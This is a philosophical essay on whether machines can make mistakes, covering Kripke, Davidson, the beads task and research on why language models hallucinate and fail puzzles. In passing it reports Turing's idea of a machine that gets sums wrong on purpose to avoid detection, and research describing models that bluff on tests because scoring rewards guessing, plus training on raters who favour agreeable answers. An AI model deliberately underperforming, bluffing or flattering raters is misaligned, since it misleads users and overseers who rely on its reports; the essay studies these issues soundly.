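Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus, and if you meant quus, you should now answer 5. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus, without doubting your memory or your arithmetic.

Your dispositions do not settle what you mean, for the same reasons as with the thermostat. They are finite, because you would die before you finished reading some numbers. They also include your errors. Suppose someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If her dispositions fix what she means, then she means some other operation and performs it perfectly, and we cannot say, as we would like to, that she means plus and keeps making the same mistake. Finally, her dispositions determine only what she will answer, not what she ought to answer.

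If you say that you learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, the sceptic asks how you know that you meant "count" and not a different operation that gives the same results only for small heaps. If you say that meaning plus is a basic fact about you, which nothing else explains, he calls this desperate, because it requires a state of a finite mind that somehow already covers infinitely many sums.

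Kripke finds a social solution in Wittgenstein. We are entitled to say that someone means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough, and nothing further inside her has to make it so. Pears, in *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book, compares the human mind to a measuring device that is part of the nature it measures and may therefore drift undetected. He wonders whether Robinson Crusoe's use of words might have drifted in this way while he had only himself to talk to. Like the thermostat, Crusoe would then have had nothing reliable to be checked against.

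In *Indeterminism and Antirealism* and the essays printed with it, Donald Davidson gives the problem a fairly simple answer. The longer we succeed in interpreting someone as meaning addition by "plus", the more reason we have to expect her to go on that way, and a wrong answer is a gap between what she intended and what she did. This describes well how we deal with one another, but Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes it true that she intended to add. Millikan replies that biological purposes can cover cases that have never come up, just as a heart has the function of pumping during exertion its owner never attempts.

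Kripke's argument therefore gives no reason to say that people follow rules but machines do not. If the sceptic cannot be answered, neither the thermostat nor its owner has a wholly internal standard of correctness. If the sceptic can be answered for people by appeal to purposes or social practice, anyone who thinks that no machine could have the same answer has to show why.

### Knowing that one may be wrong

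So far, a mistake has meant that a state fails to match the world when it should. Davidson went further in "Thought and Talk" (1975), claiming that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken. On this view, a thermostat would have no beliefs, true or false, however accurately it read the temperature.

Davidson's argument in "Rational Animals" (1982) starts with surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then empty the pocket and find none. Losing the belief is not enough to make you surprised. You also have to notice the contrast between what you thought and what you found, and so come to believe that your earlier belief was false. Davidson argued that having any single belief requires having a stock of beliefs, and that nobody can have that stock without being open to such surprises. He concluded that a believer needs the concept of belief,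 and with it the idea of a world that does not depend on what anyone thinks. If a repairman fits a new coil and a thermostat's pointer swings from 20 to 15, the thermostat loses its old state but does not register that the old reading was false.

Davidson then argued that only creatures with language can have the idea of objective truth, though he admitted that he did not know how to prove this. Two speakers who respond to the same thing and to each other can compare their responses, much as a surveyor must compare sightings from two positions to measure the distance to a tree.

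Animals are the obvious objection. Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and disappears up a nearby maple, and the dog stands barking up the oak. Malcolm thought we would be right to say the dog thinks the cat is in the oak, which would make the dog mistaken. Davidson replied that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and that it is hard to make sense of the question whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He granted that we explain and predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them, and that we often have no better method. But he added that somebody who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might wrongly explain their movements by a desire to destroy aeroplanes.

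Comparing the dog to the missile seems unfair to the dog. The desires of the people who built the missile explain its behaviour better than any desire of its own would, and Davidson conceded that we often have no such better explanation for animals. A dog that digs where it buried a bone, finds nothing and tries a yard to the left has changed its behaviour as someone who had been wrong would. The dog has no view about its own beliefs, but that does not make this description false.

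Small children are a more awkward case for Davidson's claim. In the standard false-belief test, a child watches one doll put a marble in a basket and leave, and then another doll move the marble to a box. When asked where the first doll will look for her marble, most children under about four point to the box. If this shows that they lack the concept of a false belief, Davidson's claim implies that a talkative three-year-old who says there is a biscuit in the tin does not believe it. Studies of where infants look suggest that they may have some grasp of false belief much earlier, but other laboratories have had trouble repeating several of the results. Either way, it is odd that whether a child believes there is a biscuit in the tin should depend on what these studies find.

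The philosopher Adina Roskies objects to the argument itself. In *Davidson's Master Argument*, a section of her paper on whether creatures without language can have beliefs, she argues that the picture of two creatures comparing their responses doesn't require either to have a full concept of belief, and that a thinner one might be enough.

Davidson probably described what it takes to discover that one was mistaken, as opposed to merely ceasing to be in a false state. A creature without this ability could never admit a mistake, but it might still make mistakes. Machines could have parts of the ability. A thermostat with two sensors can compare them, ignore the one that disagrees with the boiler's own thermometer and light a warning lamp, though this falls well short of understanding what truth is. Davidson declined to decide whether computers lack anything but the right origin. He held that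 communication in language is enough to show a grasp of the contrast between belief and truth. A chatbot that prints "I was wrong about that" would meet this standard if its words communicate anything, which a sceptic about machines denies.

### Borrowed standards

The most common objection to the claim that machines make mistakes is that a machine's standards belong to its designers or users. A thermostat that reads five degrees high is wrong only because the household wants to know the temperature of the room. A brewer might buy the same thermostat because it lets him set the 20 degrees printed in an old recipe and keep his vat at 15. For him, a reading of 20 at 15 degrees is not an error, though nothing inside the thermostat has changed.

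Dennett gives the example of a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Between 1966 and 1984, Panama's quarter-balboa coins were made from the same stock as American quarters, and ordinary vending machines could not distinguish them. If an owner moves the machine to Panama to take the local coins, accepting a quarter-balboa stops being a mistake and accepting a quarter becomes one. Most philosophers accept this about vending machines, but many say people are different because what a person means or believes does not depend on how anyone else uses her. They call a person's standards original and a machine's derived.

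Dennett replied that our goals are derived too. He imagined someone who wants to sleep until 2401 and builds a robot to carry her sleeping body out of danger. She cannot foresee every threat, so the robot has to find its own energy, make plans and bargain with other robots. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are only derived from hers, then ours are derived from our genes, because natural selection built our bodies to preserve those genes.

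The two cases differ because the sleeper had intentions and natural selection has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of original meaning would be circular if the functions it relied on came from somebody's purposes. Evolution, unlike a design office, can therefore supply standards that don't come from anyone's purposes. But it is not clear why that should matter to the creature. If a laboratory built one of Dretske's bacteria from bottled chemicals and released it into the sea, a bar magnet would lure it to its death just as it would a natural bacterium. Both bacteria differ from the thermostat because their errors harm them. When the thermostat reads 20 in a cold room, the household gets cold but the thermostat is unharmed.

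Training provides a second reply. Suppose a newer thermostat learns how quickly the room warms up. It stores a number for the rate, starts the heating early enough to reach 20 degrees by seven, and adjusts the number each day according to how far it missed. No engineer chose the number. It has its current value because that value worked, much as selection preserves a useful organ, and several philosophers who explain meaning by function count learning as a kind of selection. If somebody leaves a window open one night, the stored number will be wrong for that night. Dretske himself told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original meaning by learning, although it could not have any when it was made.

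In 1950, Turing wanted his definition of a machine to include working machines whose operation their engineers cannot satisfactorily describe because they used "a method which is largely experimental". That fits large language models well. Training adjusts billions of numbers in whatever direction improves the model's predictions, and parts of the network develop functions that nobody planned.

The objection that the machine's standards are borrowed still partly holds. The learning thermostat adjusts its own number, but the household wanted 20 degrees by seven. Children also take their standards from others, but a pupil who has learned to add can use those standards to find a mistake in her sums that her teacher missed, argue about it, and sometimes correct the teacher. The old thermostat can do nothing like this, so the objection applies fully to it.

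The argument also holds to a degree against language models. If a model trained only to predict text produces a falsehood that was the most likely continuation, it has succeeded at what it was trained to do. We call the sentence a mistake because we wanted the truth. If developers then also reward the model for accurate answers, it has been shaped partly by accuracy, or at least by what the people and programs giving the rewards rated as accurate. An error is then no longer a failure only by the user's standard, although the model may still have nothing at stake in being right.

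### How much error a thinker can make

Imagine that the thermostat reads 20 when the room is at 15, 3 when it is at 16 and 88 when it is at 17, with no pattern. It would soon make more sense to say that the device does not measure temperature than to call each reading a mistake. On a historical account of function, the readings could still count as mistakes, because measuring temperature is what the device is for. But it has that function only if it or earlier thermostats succeeded in measuring temperature in the past.

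Davidson thought that belief works in the same way. Somebody who is wrong about which tree the cat climbed must be right about a great deal else, such as what cats and trees are and that cats can climb. If we took her to be wrong about all of that too, we would have no reason to say that her belief was about a cat. Most of her beliefs must also fit together logically. Davidson called irrationality "a disease or perturbation of reason", which only a creature with reason can suffer from. Dennett reached a similar view by considering how we predict behavior. We predict what an agent will do by assuming that it believes and wants roughly what it should in its situation and acts accordingly, and this method fails on something too irrational.

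In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that either view could support attributing a mind to a language model, if we can make sense of its behaviour as largely rational and true. On either view, a system could also be too wrong to have a mind, but only if its errors were so widespread that we could not make sense of its behaviour.

In the 1980s, researchers disputed whether experiments could show that people themselves are irrational. Psychologists had found that people often break the rules of logic and probability, for example by rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that such results could not show that people lack the underlying competence to reason. He held that we can find out which principles of reasoning are correct only by systematizing ordinary people's considered intuitions. In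 his view, a theory of people's competence rests on the same intuitions, so it must agree with those principles. He concluded that the apparent failures must have come from passing lapses or illusions, from mathematics the subjects had never learned, or from experimenters judging them by the wrong rule.

Stephen Stich replied in 1985 that people's considered intuitions may be wrong. Many gamblers believe, even after calm reflection, that a run of reds makes black more likely, which is false. He also rejected the argument that evolution must have made us rational. An animal that avoids any food it ate before falling ill will often blame the wrong food, but it may live longer than an animal that waits for good evidence.

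Stich seems to have the stronger argument, because Cohen uses the same intuitions to define both people's reasoning ability and the standard for judging it, so no result could count against human competence. But even if Stich is entirely right, the experiments show only that people reason badly. Neither man doubted that the subjects were thinking, even those who got every question wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly observe that nobody takes such fallacies to prove that people are incapable of judging probabilities.

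Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) asked how much rationality a believer needs. Perfect consistency is out of reach for anything finite. The standard way to test whether a set of statements is consistent is to go through every combination of true and false, and for *n* independent statements there are 2ⁿ combinations. Cherniak took the example of 138 beliefs, which is far fewer than anybody has. They give

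2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹

combinations. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 million billion years. So a thinker cannot have to notice every contradiction among its beliefs, whether it is made of cells or silicon. Cherniak required only that it draw some of the sound inferences open to it and remove some of the inconsistencies. He did not say exactly how many, and there may be no exact number. The requirement still rules out the scrambled thermostat, and it leaves room for people as we find them.

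There is thus a limit to how much a thinker can get wrong. A thinker may also have to be capable of error, even if it never actually makes one. When the room is at 15 degrees and a repaired thermostat reads 15, the reading is correct only because 20 would have been incorrect. A rock is neither right nor wrong about the temperature. If beliefs are states that can be true, they must generally be states of a kind that can also be false, but a creature that happened to have only true beliefs would still be thinking as much as we are.

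Even this may be too strong as a claim about thinkers rather than their thoughts. Many theologians have believed in a God who thinks and cannot be mistaken, and the idea is not obviously contradictory. Such a God's thoughts would still represent the world as being one way and not another. A finite thinker has to rely on signs that can mislead, as the warm air misled the thermostat, and so could be wrong even if it never is. Someone who argues that machines do not think because they never err therefore has to show that nothing in a machine can be assessed for truth, and even a long run of correct answers could not show that.

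## Jumping to conclusions in people and in machines

A thinker that relies on signs can go wrong even when every part of it works properly. Suppose a doctor sees a child on the first day of an illness, when a common disease and a rare one produce the same symptoms. If she diagnoses either disease from those symptoms, she will be wrong whenever the child has the other. She can risk that mistake or give no diagnosis, and a computer program working from the same symptoms would face the same choice.

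The doctor still has to act, because sending the child home is also a decision. A program can be in the same position, so Kathryn Schulz's explanation that human error comes from inductive reasoning applies to machines too.

Jumping to conclusions can mean settling on an answer before the evidence makes it certain, as the doctor does whenever she names a disease on the first day. It can also mean settling on an answer before gathering available evidence, as she would if she skipped a quick blood test that distinguishes the two diseases. Skipping the test is easier to criticise, though fair criticism would consider how much the test costs and how dangerous the diseases are.

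### Turing on induction and learning

Turing called this kind of reasoning scientific induction, which means drawing conclusions about other cases from observed ones. He used the term broadly, writing that a burnt child who fears the fire and avoids it is applying scientific induction, mostly without knowing it. As an example of induction gone wrong, he said that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Their reasoning is sensible, but they have met too few people to support the conclusion.

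Turing thought that adults form their low opinion of machines in the same way. A man sees thousands of machines in his lifetime, finds that each is ugly and good for one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines have to be like that. If Turing was right, people believe that machines cannot jump to conclusions partly because they have generalized too quickly from the machines they have seen.

Machines that reason by induction are now common. In the annotated edition of Turing's paper in *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009), Ford, Glymour and Hayes mention programs that detect likely credit card fraud. Such a program may block a customer's card on the first day of her holiday, because thieves also tend to use cards in unfamiliar places. The program is still working properly, and its guess may have been a good one given its evidence. Saygin, another annotator, remarks that the programs that predict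 her own spending must make mistakes, because she gets so much junk mail about financing her "second home".

Turing applied the point to learning near the end of the paper, where he wrote that learned processes never produce complete certainty, because if they did, nobody could unlearn them. An English child who was absolutely certain that everybody speaks English would have to explain away the first French person she met, so a learner that can correct itself has to hold its conclusions less firmly.

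The sentence just before this one is puzzling. Turing had proposed to prepare a machine for the imitation game by teaching it as one teaches a child. In the printed text, he adds that "human fallibility" is then likely to be "omitted" in a rather natural way, without special coaching. But his reason, that learning never gives certainty, suggests that a taught machine would be fallible. Jack Copeland, who edited the reprint in *The Essential Turing* (Turing 2004), notes that "omitted" is presumably a misprint. The 2009 edition prints the word without comment. "Emitted", which differs by one letter, would make sense of the passage, but this is only a guess.

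Turing also asked his readers to reconcile the sentence with his earlier remarks about a machine that gets sums wrong on purpose to avoid detection. The two are fairly easy to reconcile if the word is a misprint. A programmer has to add mistakes to a machine that calculates perfectly, but a machine that has learned from experience will make some of its own.

### Two jars of beads

Psychologists use the beads task to measure how soon people settle on an answer. One jar holds 85 red beads and 15 blue, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter secretly chooses a jar at random and draws beads from it one at a time, returning each bead before drawing the next. The participant may see as many beads as he likes before saying which jar they come from.

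Suppose the first *n* beads are all red. Since the jars were equally likely at the start, the probability that the beads come from the mostly red jar is

P(mostly red jar | *n* reds) = 0.85ⁿ / (0.85ⁿ + 0.15ⁿ).

This is 85 percent after one red bead, 97 percent after two and 99.5 percent after three. A participant who always decides after one bead will be wrong 15 percent of the time, and one who waits for three beads of the same color will still sometimes be wrong, even if he reasons carefully.

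Deciding after one bead isn't necessarily rash if there is a prize for the right answer and each bead costs money. A second bead on its own doesn't improve the participant's chance of being right, which is still 85 percent on average. If the second bead matches the first, he keeps his guess, and if it doesn't, the jars are equally likely again and he has to guess blindly.

A second bead can help only if he is prepared to draw a third when the first two differ. He then goes with the majority, and his chance of being right rises to

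0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.939,

a gain of 0.089 over guessing after one bead. He always pays for the second bead and pays for the third 25.5 percent of the time, so the plan uses 1.255 extra beads on average. It breaks even when a bead costs

0.089 / 1.255 ≈ 0.071

of the prize. If the prize is £10 and a bead costs more than about 71p, he should guess after one bead, because no longer plan does better at that price. The same kind of calculation gives the best rule at other prices.

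| Cost of a bead, as a share of the prize | Rule with the highest expected payoff |
|---|---|
| More than 35% | Guess without drawing |
| 7.1% to 35% | Draw one bead and guess |
| 1.6% to 7.1% | Draw until one colour is two ahead |
| 0.3% to 1.6% | Draw until one colour is three ahead |

In "Probabilistic Judgements in Deluded and Non-Deluded Subjects" (1988), Huq, Garety and Hemsley compared people with delusions, other psychiatric patients and people with no psychiatric illness on a task of this kind. The people with delusions decided after fewer beads and were more certain of their answers. This suggested that delusions might come from a general habit of deciding too soon. For example, a man who sees two strangers glance at him might conclude that they are following him, while others would wait to see whether the strangers turned the corner.

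Later work supports part of this. Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2016) pooled dozens of studies in a meta-analysis, "Psychosis, Delusions and the 'Jumping to Conclusions' Reasoning Bias", and found that people with psychosis decided on less evidence than healthy people. The difference was moderate, and the link with delusions was weaker. Tripoli and colleagues (2021) found in a large European sample that differences in IQ statistically accounted for most of the gap between patients and others.

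It is also hard to say that the patients in the 1988 experiment reasoned badly. One red bead makes the mostly red jar 85 percent likely, and Huq and colleagues observed that by the standard of probability theory the comparison groups were, if anything, too cautious. The standard task has no penalty for drawing more beads, so someone who cared only about being right would never stop drawing. Everybody stops for some other reason, such as boredom, and the experiment does not measure how much that reason should count.

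A short computer program can play the same game by reading the colour of the first bead and naming the jar with more beads of that colour. It answers before the evidence is conclusive, even though it could have gathered more without penalty, and it is wrong exactly as often as a person who decides after one bead. A machine can therefore jump to conclusions, but nobody would think this program had a mind, so the habit can't be much of a sign of having one either.

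### Short cuts and their costs

People seldom work out probabilities as in the table. They mostly use heuristics, rules of thumb that reach an answer quickly by ignoring some of the evidence or skipping some of the calculation. Turing admitted using one himself. He said machines often surprised him because he worked out what they would do in a "hurried, slipshod fashion", assuming, for example, that the voltage at one point was the same as at another. He was often wrong, and by the time he ran the experiment he had forgotten the assumption.

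In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a distinction between fast, effortless thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He described fast thinking as "a machine for jumping to conclusions". One of his examples is an ambiguous shape that people read as B between an A and a C, but as 13 between a 12 and a 14. They don't notice that they have chosen between two readings. He thought that jumping to conclusions makes sense when the conclusions are usually right, mistakes don't do too much harm and the jump saves a lot of effort.

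Critics of thinking machines had said that people jump to conclusions because they are not machines. Kahneman's phrase reverses this by comparing the part of us that jumps to conclusions to a machine. The metaphor fits the experience of misreading a shape or a face, which happens automatically and before we have considered anything, but it does not show that people are machines.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths gave the idea a more exact form in "Resource-Rational Analysis" (2020). They proposed that a good way of thinking is the one, among those the brain can carry out, that gives the greatest value of

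expected benefit of the answer − expected cost of reaching it.

Thinking takes time and mental effort. Suppose someone guesses a stranger's age by starting from her own and adjusting a little at a time. Each adjustment takes effort but improves the guess by less than the last. At some point it is best to stop, even though her guess is still too close to her own age. Psychologists call this an anchoring bias, and on the resource-rational account it may be what a mind does when it uses limited resources well.

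Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020), in "The Importance of Constraints on Constraints", objected that the account does not limit which constraints a theorist may assume, so the theorist can choose ones that fit whatever people do. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argued in the same year that people fail in ways that limited resources do not explain. The account also risks a regress, because finding the best short cut itself takes effort. Lieder and Griffiths can answer that evolution and learning do much of the searching over a long time, but that leaves open how close to the best short cuts they have come.

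The critics seem right that a bias is not efficient just because someone can propose a demand on time or effort that would make it so. But this dispute matters little to the argument from error. People make hasty mistakes whether their short cuts are nearly ideal or merely good enough, and machines with limited time need short cuts too. A chess program with five seconds for a move has to stop searching at some point, and it may give up its queen for an attack that a slightly longer search would have shown to fail.

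### Why language models guess

Large language models produce plausible falsehoods, which are more like jumping to conclusions than losing a queen at chess is. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

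The paper traces such answers first to pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a huge collection of text. Even if the text contained no errors, the model would produce some. To show this, Kalai and colleagues considered the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, on a test where half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors. A model's probabilities can serve as a judge, since we can count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that

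error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

Here *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* measures how far off the model's probabilities are on one simple check. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so *V*/*E* is tiny, and ordinary pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If nothing in the text distinguishes a true birthday from a false one, the misjudgement rate may approach one half, and the model will then be wrong nearly every time it states a birthday.

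An idea of Turing's from outside his work on thinking machines gives an estimate of how many facts are as hopeless as this. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is 12 in 100. The share of things seen exactly once is a rough estimate of how much remains unseen. By similar reasoning, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

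The model could still decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it usually does not because later training and testing reward guesses. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer. A model that has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points from answering, which is more than nothing only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If wrong answers cost nothing, *k* is zero, and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. A test-setter who wants answers only when confidence is above a threshold *t* should set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). This gives 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. (The paper prints 2 points for 75 percent, but this does not agree with its own formula.)

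The same rule applies to the beads. Someone who has seen one red bead is 85 percent confident, so he should name a jar if a mistake loses him 3 points and say "I don't know" if it loses him 9. After a second red bead, he should name a jar in both cases.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. They compare the models to students who bluff in exams. People also learn outside school, where making up someone's birthday soon leads to embarrassment, but models are always in "test-taking" mode.

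OpenAI's results illustrate the incentive. In 2025 it compared two of its small models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. The older model looks slightly better if only correct answers count. If each mistake also lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 on a hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

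These figures fit the theory but don't prove that marking schemes cause most hallucinations. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives another explanation, which is that developers train models on human ratings, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that rewarding models for sounding confident encourages detailed fabrications.

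People who judge models' answers also take shortcuts. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators assess answers from several unnamed models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features, and they accepted wrong answers that were well written. If ratings like these guide training, evaluators' hasty judgements may help to produce models that state falsehoods confidently.

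The other explanation is mathematical. Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that no language model can match the truth on every possible question, and they count any failure to do so as hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the word in its ordinary sense when they say that hallucination is not inevitable. They describe a simple system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates in that sense, though most people would find it useless. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise explains to general readers that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can decline to answer them.

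Hallucinations persisted even in the most advanced systems, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### Puzzles with a tempting answer

Language models have made some mistakes much like those of people in a hurry. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost five cents.

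In "Human-like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases..." (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave new puzzles of this type to a series of OpenAI's models. The smallest models mostly gave answers that made little sense. As the models grew larger, they increasingly gave the tempting wrong answer, as a hasty person would. This tendency largely disappeared in the models behind ChatGPT, which often wrote out their working but remained fairly accurate when the researchers made them answer at once. The models tested are now several generations old, and newer ones can learn from the many discussions of such puzzles published since.

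Grzankowski and colleagues describe two further parallels. In the first, many people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. Early or small language models often did the same. In the second, people who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" later remember confidently but wrongly that it contained "sleep". The usual explanation is that the related words activate "sleep" in memory. Some hallucinations may arise in a similar way, when a model supplies a false detail that fits the context.

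Models have also jumped to conclusions in less familiar settings. In "LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation", Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks they could do well from one full set of instructions, but revealed the instructions a little at a time. Performance fell by 39 percent on average. The models often guessed at missing details, offered a complete solution too early and kept relying on it after later messages showed it was wrong. This resembles the beads task because more evidence was coming and the models could have asked for it.

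Working step by step helps with some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues report that in ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length, went through the word letter by letter and correctly found one. But training models to reason can also make them less cautious. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench*, a collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, for instance because they leave out a necessary fact. They found that reasoning training made models 24 percent worse at declining, on average.

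Both people and machines, therefore, jump to conclusions. The fraud detector does it by design, and language models have done it on simple puzzles and in long conversations. Some machines, such as calculators, never do it, because we only ask them questions that the rules of arithmetic settle. People rarely jump to conclusions about sums like 2 + 3 either, so the example of calculators gives little support to a contrast between people and machines.

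### The same answer by different routes

One may object that a machine only appears to jump to conclusions. A person who answers "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle has probably treated "a dollar more" as "a dollar". A language model might give the same answer because "ten cents" often follows such puzzles in the text it learned from. If so, the model has repeated the result of someone else's hasty judgement without making one itself.

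Different processes can produce the same output, but researchers can sometimes tell them apart by changing the question. Suppose the bat-and-ball puzzle is changed so that the bat costs a dollar and the two together cost $1.10. The ball then costs ten cents, and a person in a hurry will get this right. A system that had merely stored the solution to the original puzzle might say five cents. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new puzzles, which makes the simplest kind of copying unlikely, though a model could still have learned a pattern common to many puzzles.

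People often save effort by taking short cuts, but a language model saves none by inventing a birthday, since "I don't know" is at least as short. Lieder and Griffiths' account therefore does not explain the invention, and the incentive to guess explains it better. The closest human comparison is then a student bluffing in an exam, who may not believe what he writes.

DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays also support the objection. Someone who jumps to a conclusion usually ends up holding it, but a model that gives a new date each time does not seem to have settled on any. But the models that Laban and colleagues tested kept to their early guesses and built on them, even when new information counted against those guesses. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence from Kadavath and colleagues (2022) that larger models can judge fairly well how likely their own answers are to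 be right. Such a model may therefore contain some uncertainty even when its answer sounds confident, although this does not show that the model is aware of being uncertain.

The objection succeeds against anyone who argues that a machine must think like us because it makes our mistakes. It gives less support to the argument that machines do not think because they never jump to conclusions. Two jurors may convict a man before hearing the defence, one because he has a shifty face and the other because she wants to get home for dinner. Both have jumped to a conclusion, though in quite different ways. To exclude the machine, a critic has to say which ways of reaching a conclusion count as judging and show that the machine uses none of them, which cannot be done by counting its hasty mistakes.

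## What the pattern of a machine's errors shows about its abilities

The number of mistakes a machine makes is weak evidence about its abilities, but the kind of mistake may matter more. A child who answers "54" when asked for 7 × 8 has probably learned her tables imperfectly, while one who answers "Tuesday" has probably not understood the question. People who argue that machines' errors show they lack minds think machines make too many mistakes of the second kind. René Descartes gave an early version of this argument in Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637).

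Descartes imagined a machine built to look and move like a human being. He allowed that it might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt if you touched it in a certain place. But he thought it could never put words together to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. He also thought that such machines might do many things as well as we do, or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show that they acted from the arrangement of their parts and not from knowledge.

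He based this on the view that human reason is a "universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought that in practice nobody could fit enough parts into one machine to deal with everything that happens in life. He made the same argument about animals, which surpass us at some tasks and are helpless at others. He remarked that a clock, made only of wheels and springs, keeps time more accurately than we can.

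Descartes thought that great skill at one thing alongside helplessness at another was a sign of mindlessness. He knew that people make mistakes, and he did not treat error in general as such a sign. People are uneven too, and a chess champion may be unable to boil an egg, but Descartes could answer that she would soon learn. His claim about the number of parts is harder to defend now, because one computer can run any number of programs, and large language models give sensible answers to a vast range of remarks. People still make his inference from uneven failures, which doesn't depend on that claim.

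### The robustness strategy

Grzankowski and colleagues call the modern form of the argument the robustness strategy. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests, so the tutor concludes that she understands arithmetic. She then takes tests set by other instructors and does no better than chance. The tutor now suspects that she cheated, or that he reused old questions and she memorised the answers. The robustness strategy applies roughly the same reasoning to language models.

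1. If a model has a certain ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of that type.
3. So we should be less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

This conclusion is more modest than Descartes's, since it only justifies being less confident that the machine has one particular ability. The tutor's student may not understand arithmetic, but memorising a page of answers also takes a mind. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, similarly separates competence at tasks from agency. He lists as misconceptions both the claim that language models have no understanding at all and the claim that they think like people, and recommends asking which concrete tasks a given system can reliably perform.

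The argument can go wrong at each step. The task may have been impossible. Hardly any task depends on one ability alone, since even a sum requires the student to read the examiner's handwriting. Something other than a lack of the ability may also explain the failure better. All three problems came up in a dispute about puzzles.

### Puzzles of increasing size

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves while the rules stay the same.

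Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. The models usually solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell almost to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks.

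Other results made this look like a lack of understanding. When Shojaee and colleagues put a complete method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Near those sizes, the models also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more.

Their performance was also uneven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first error, but only about four in River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own is present. Three pairs can cross in 11 trips. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, the models are like the student who memorised her tutor's questions.

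Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, as Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles from a later version of their paper, but noted that most of the models had already failed with three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which allow far fewer workable plans.

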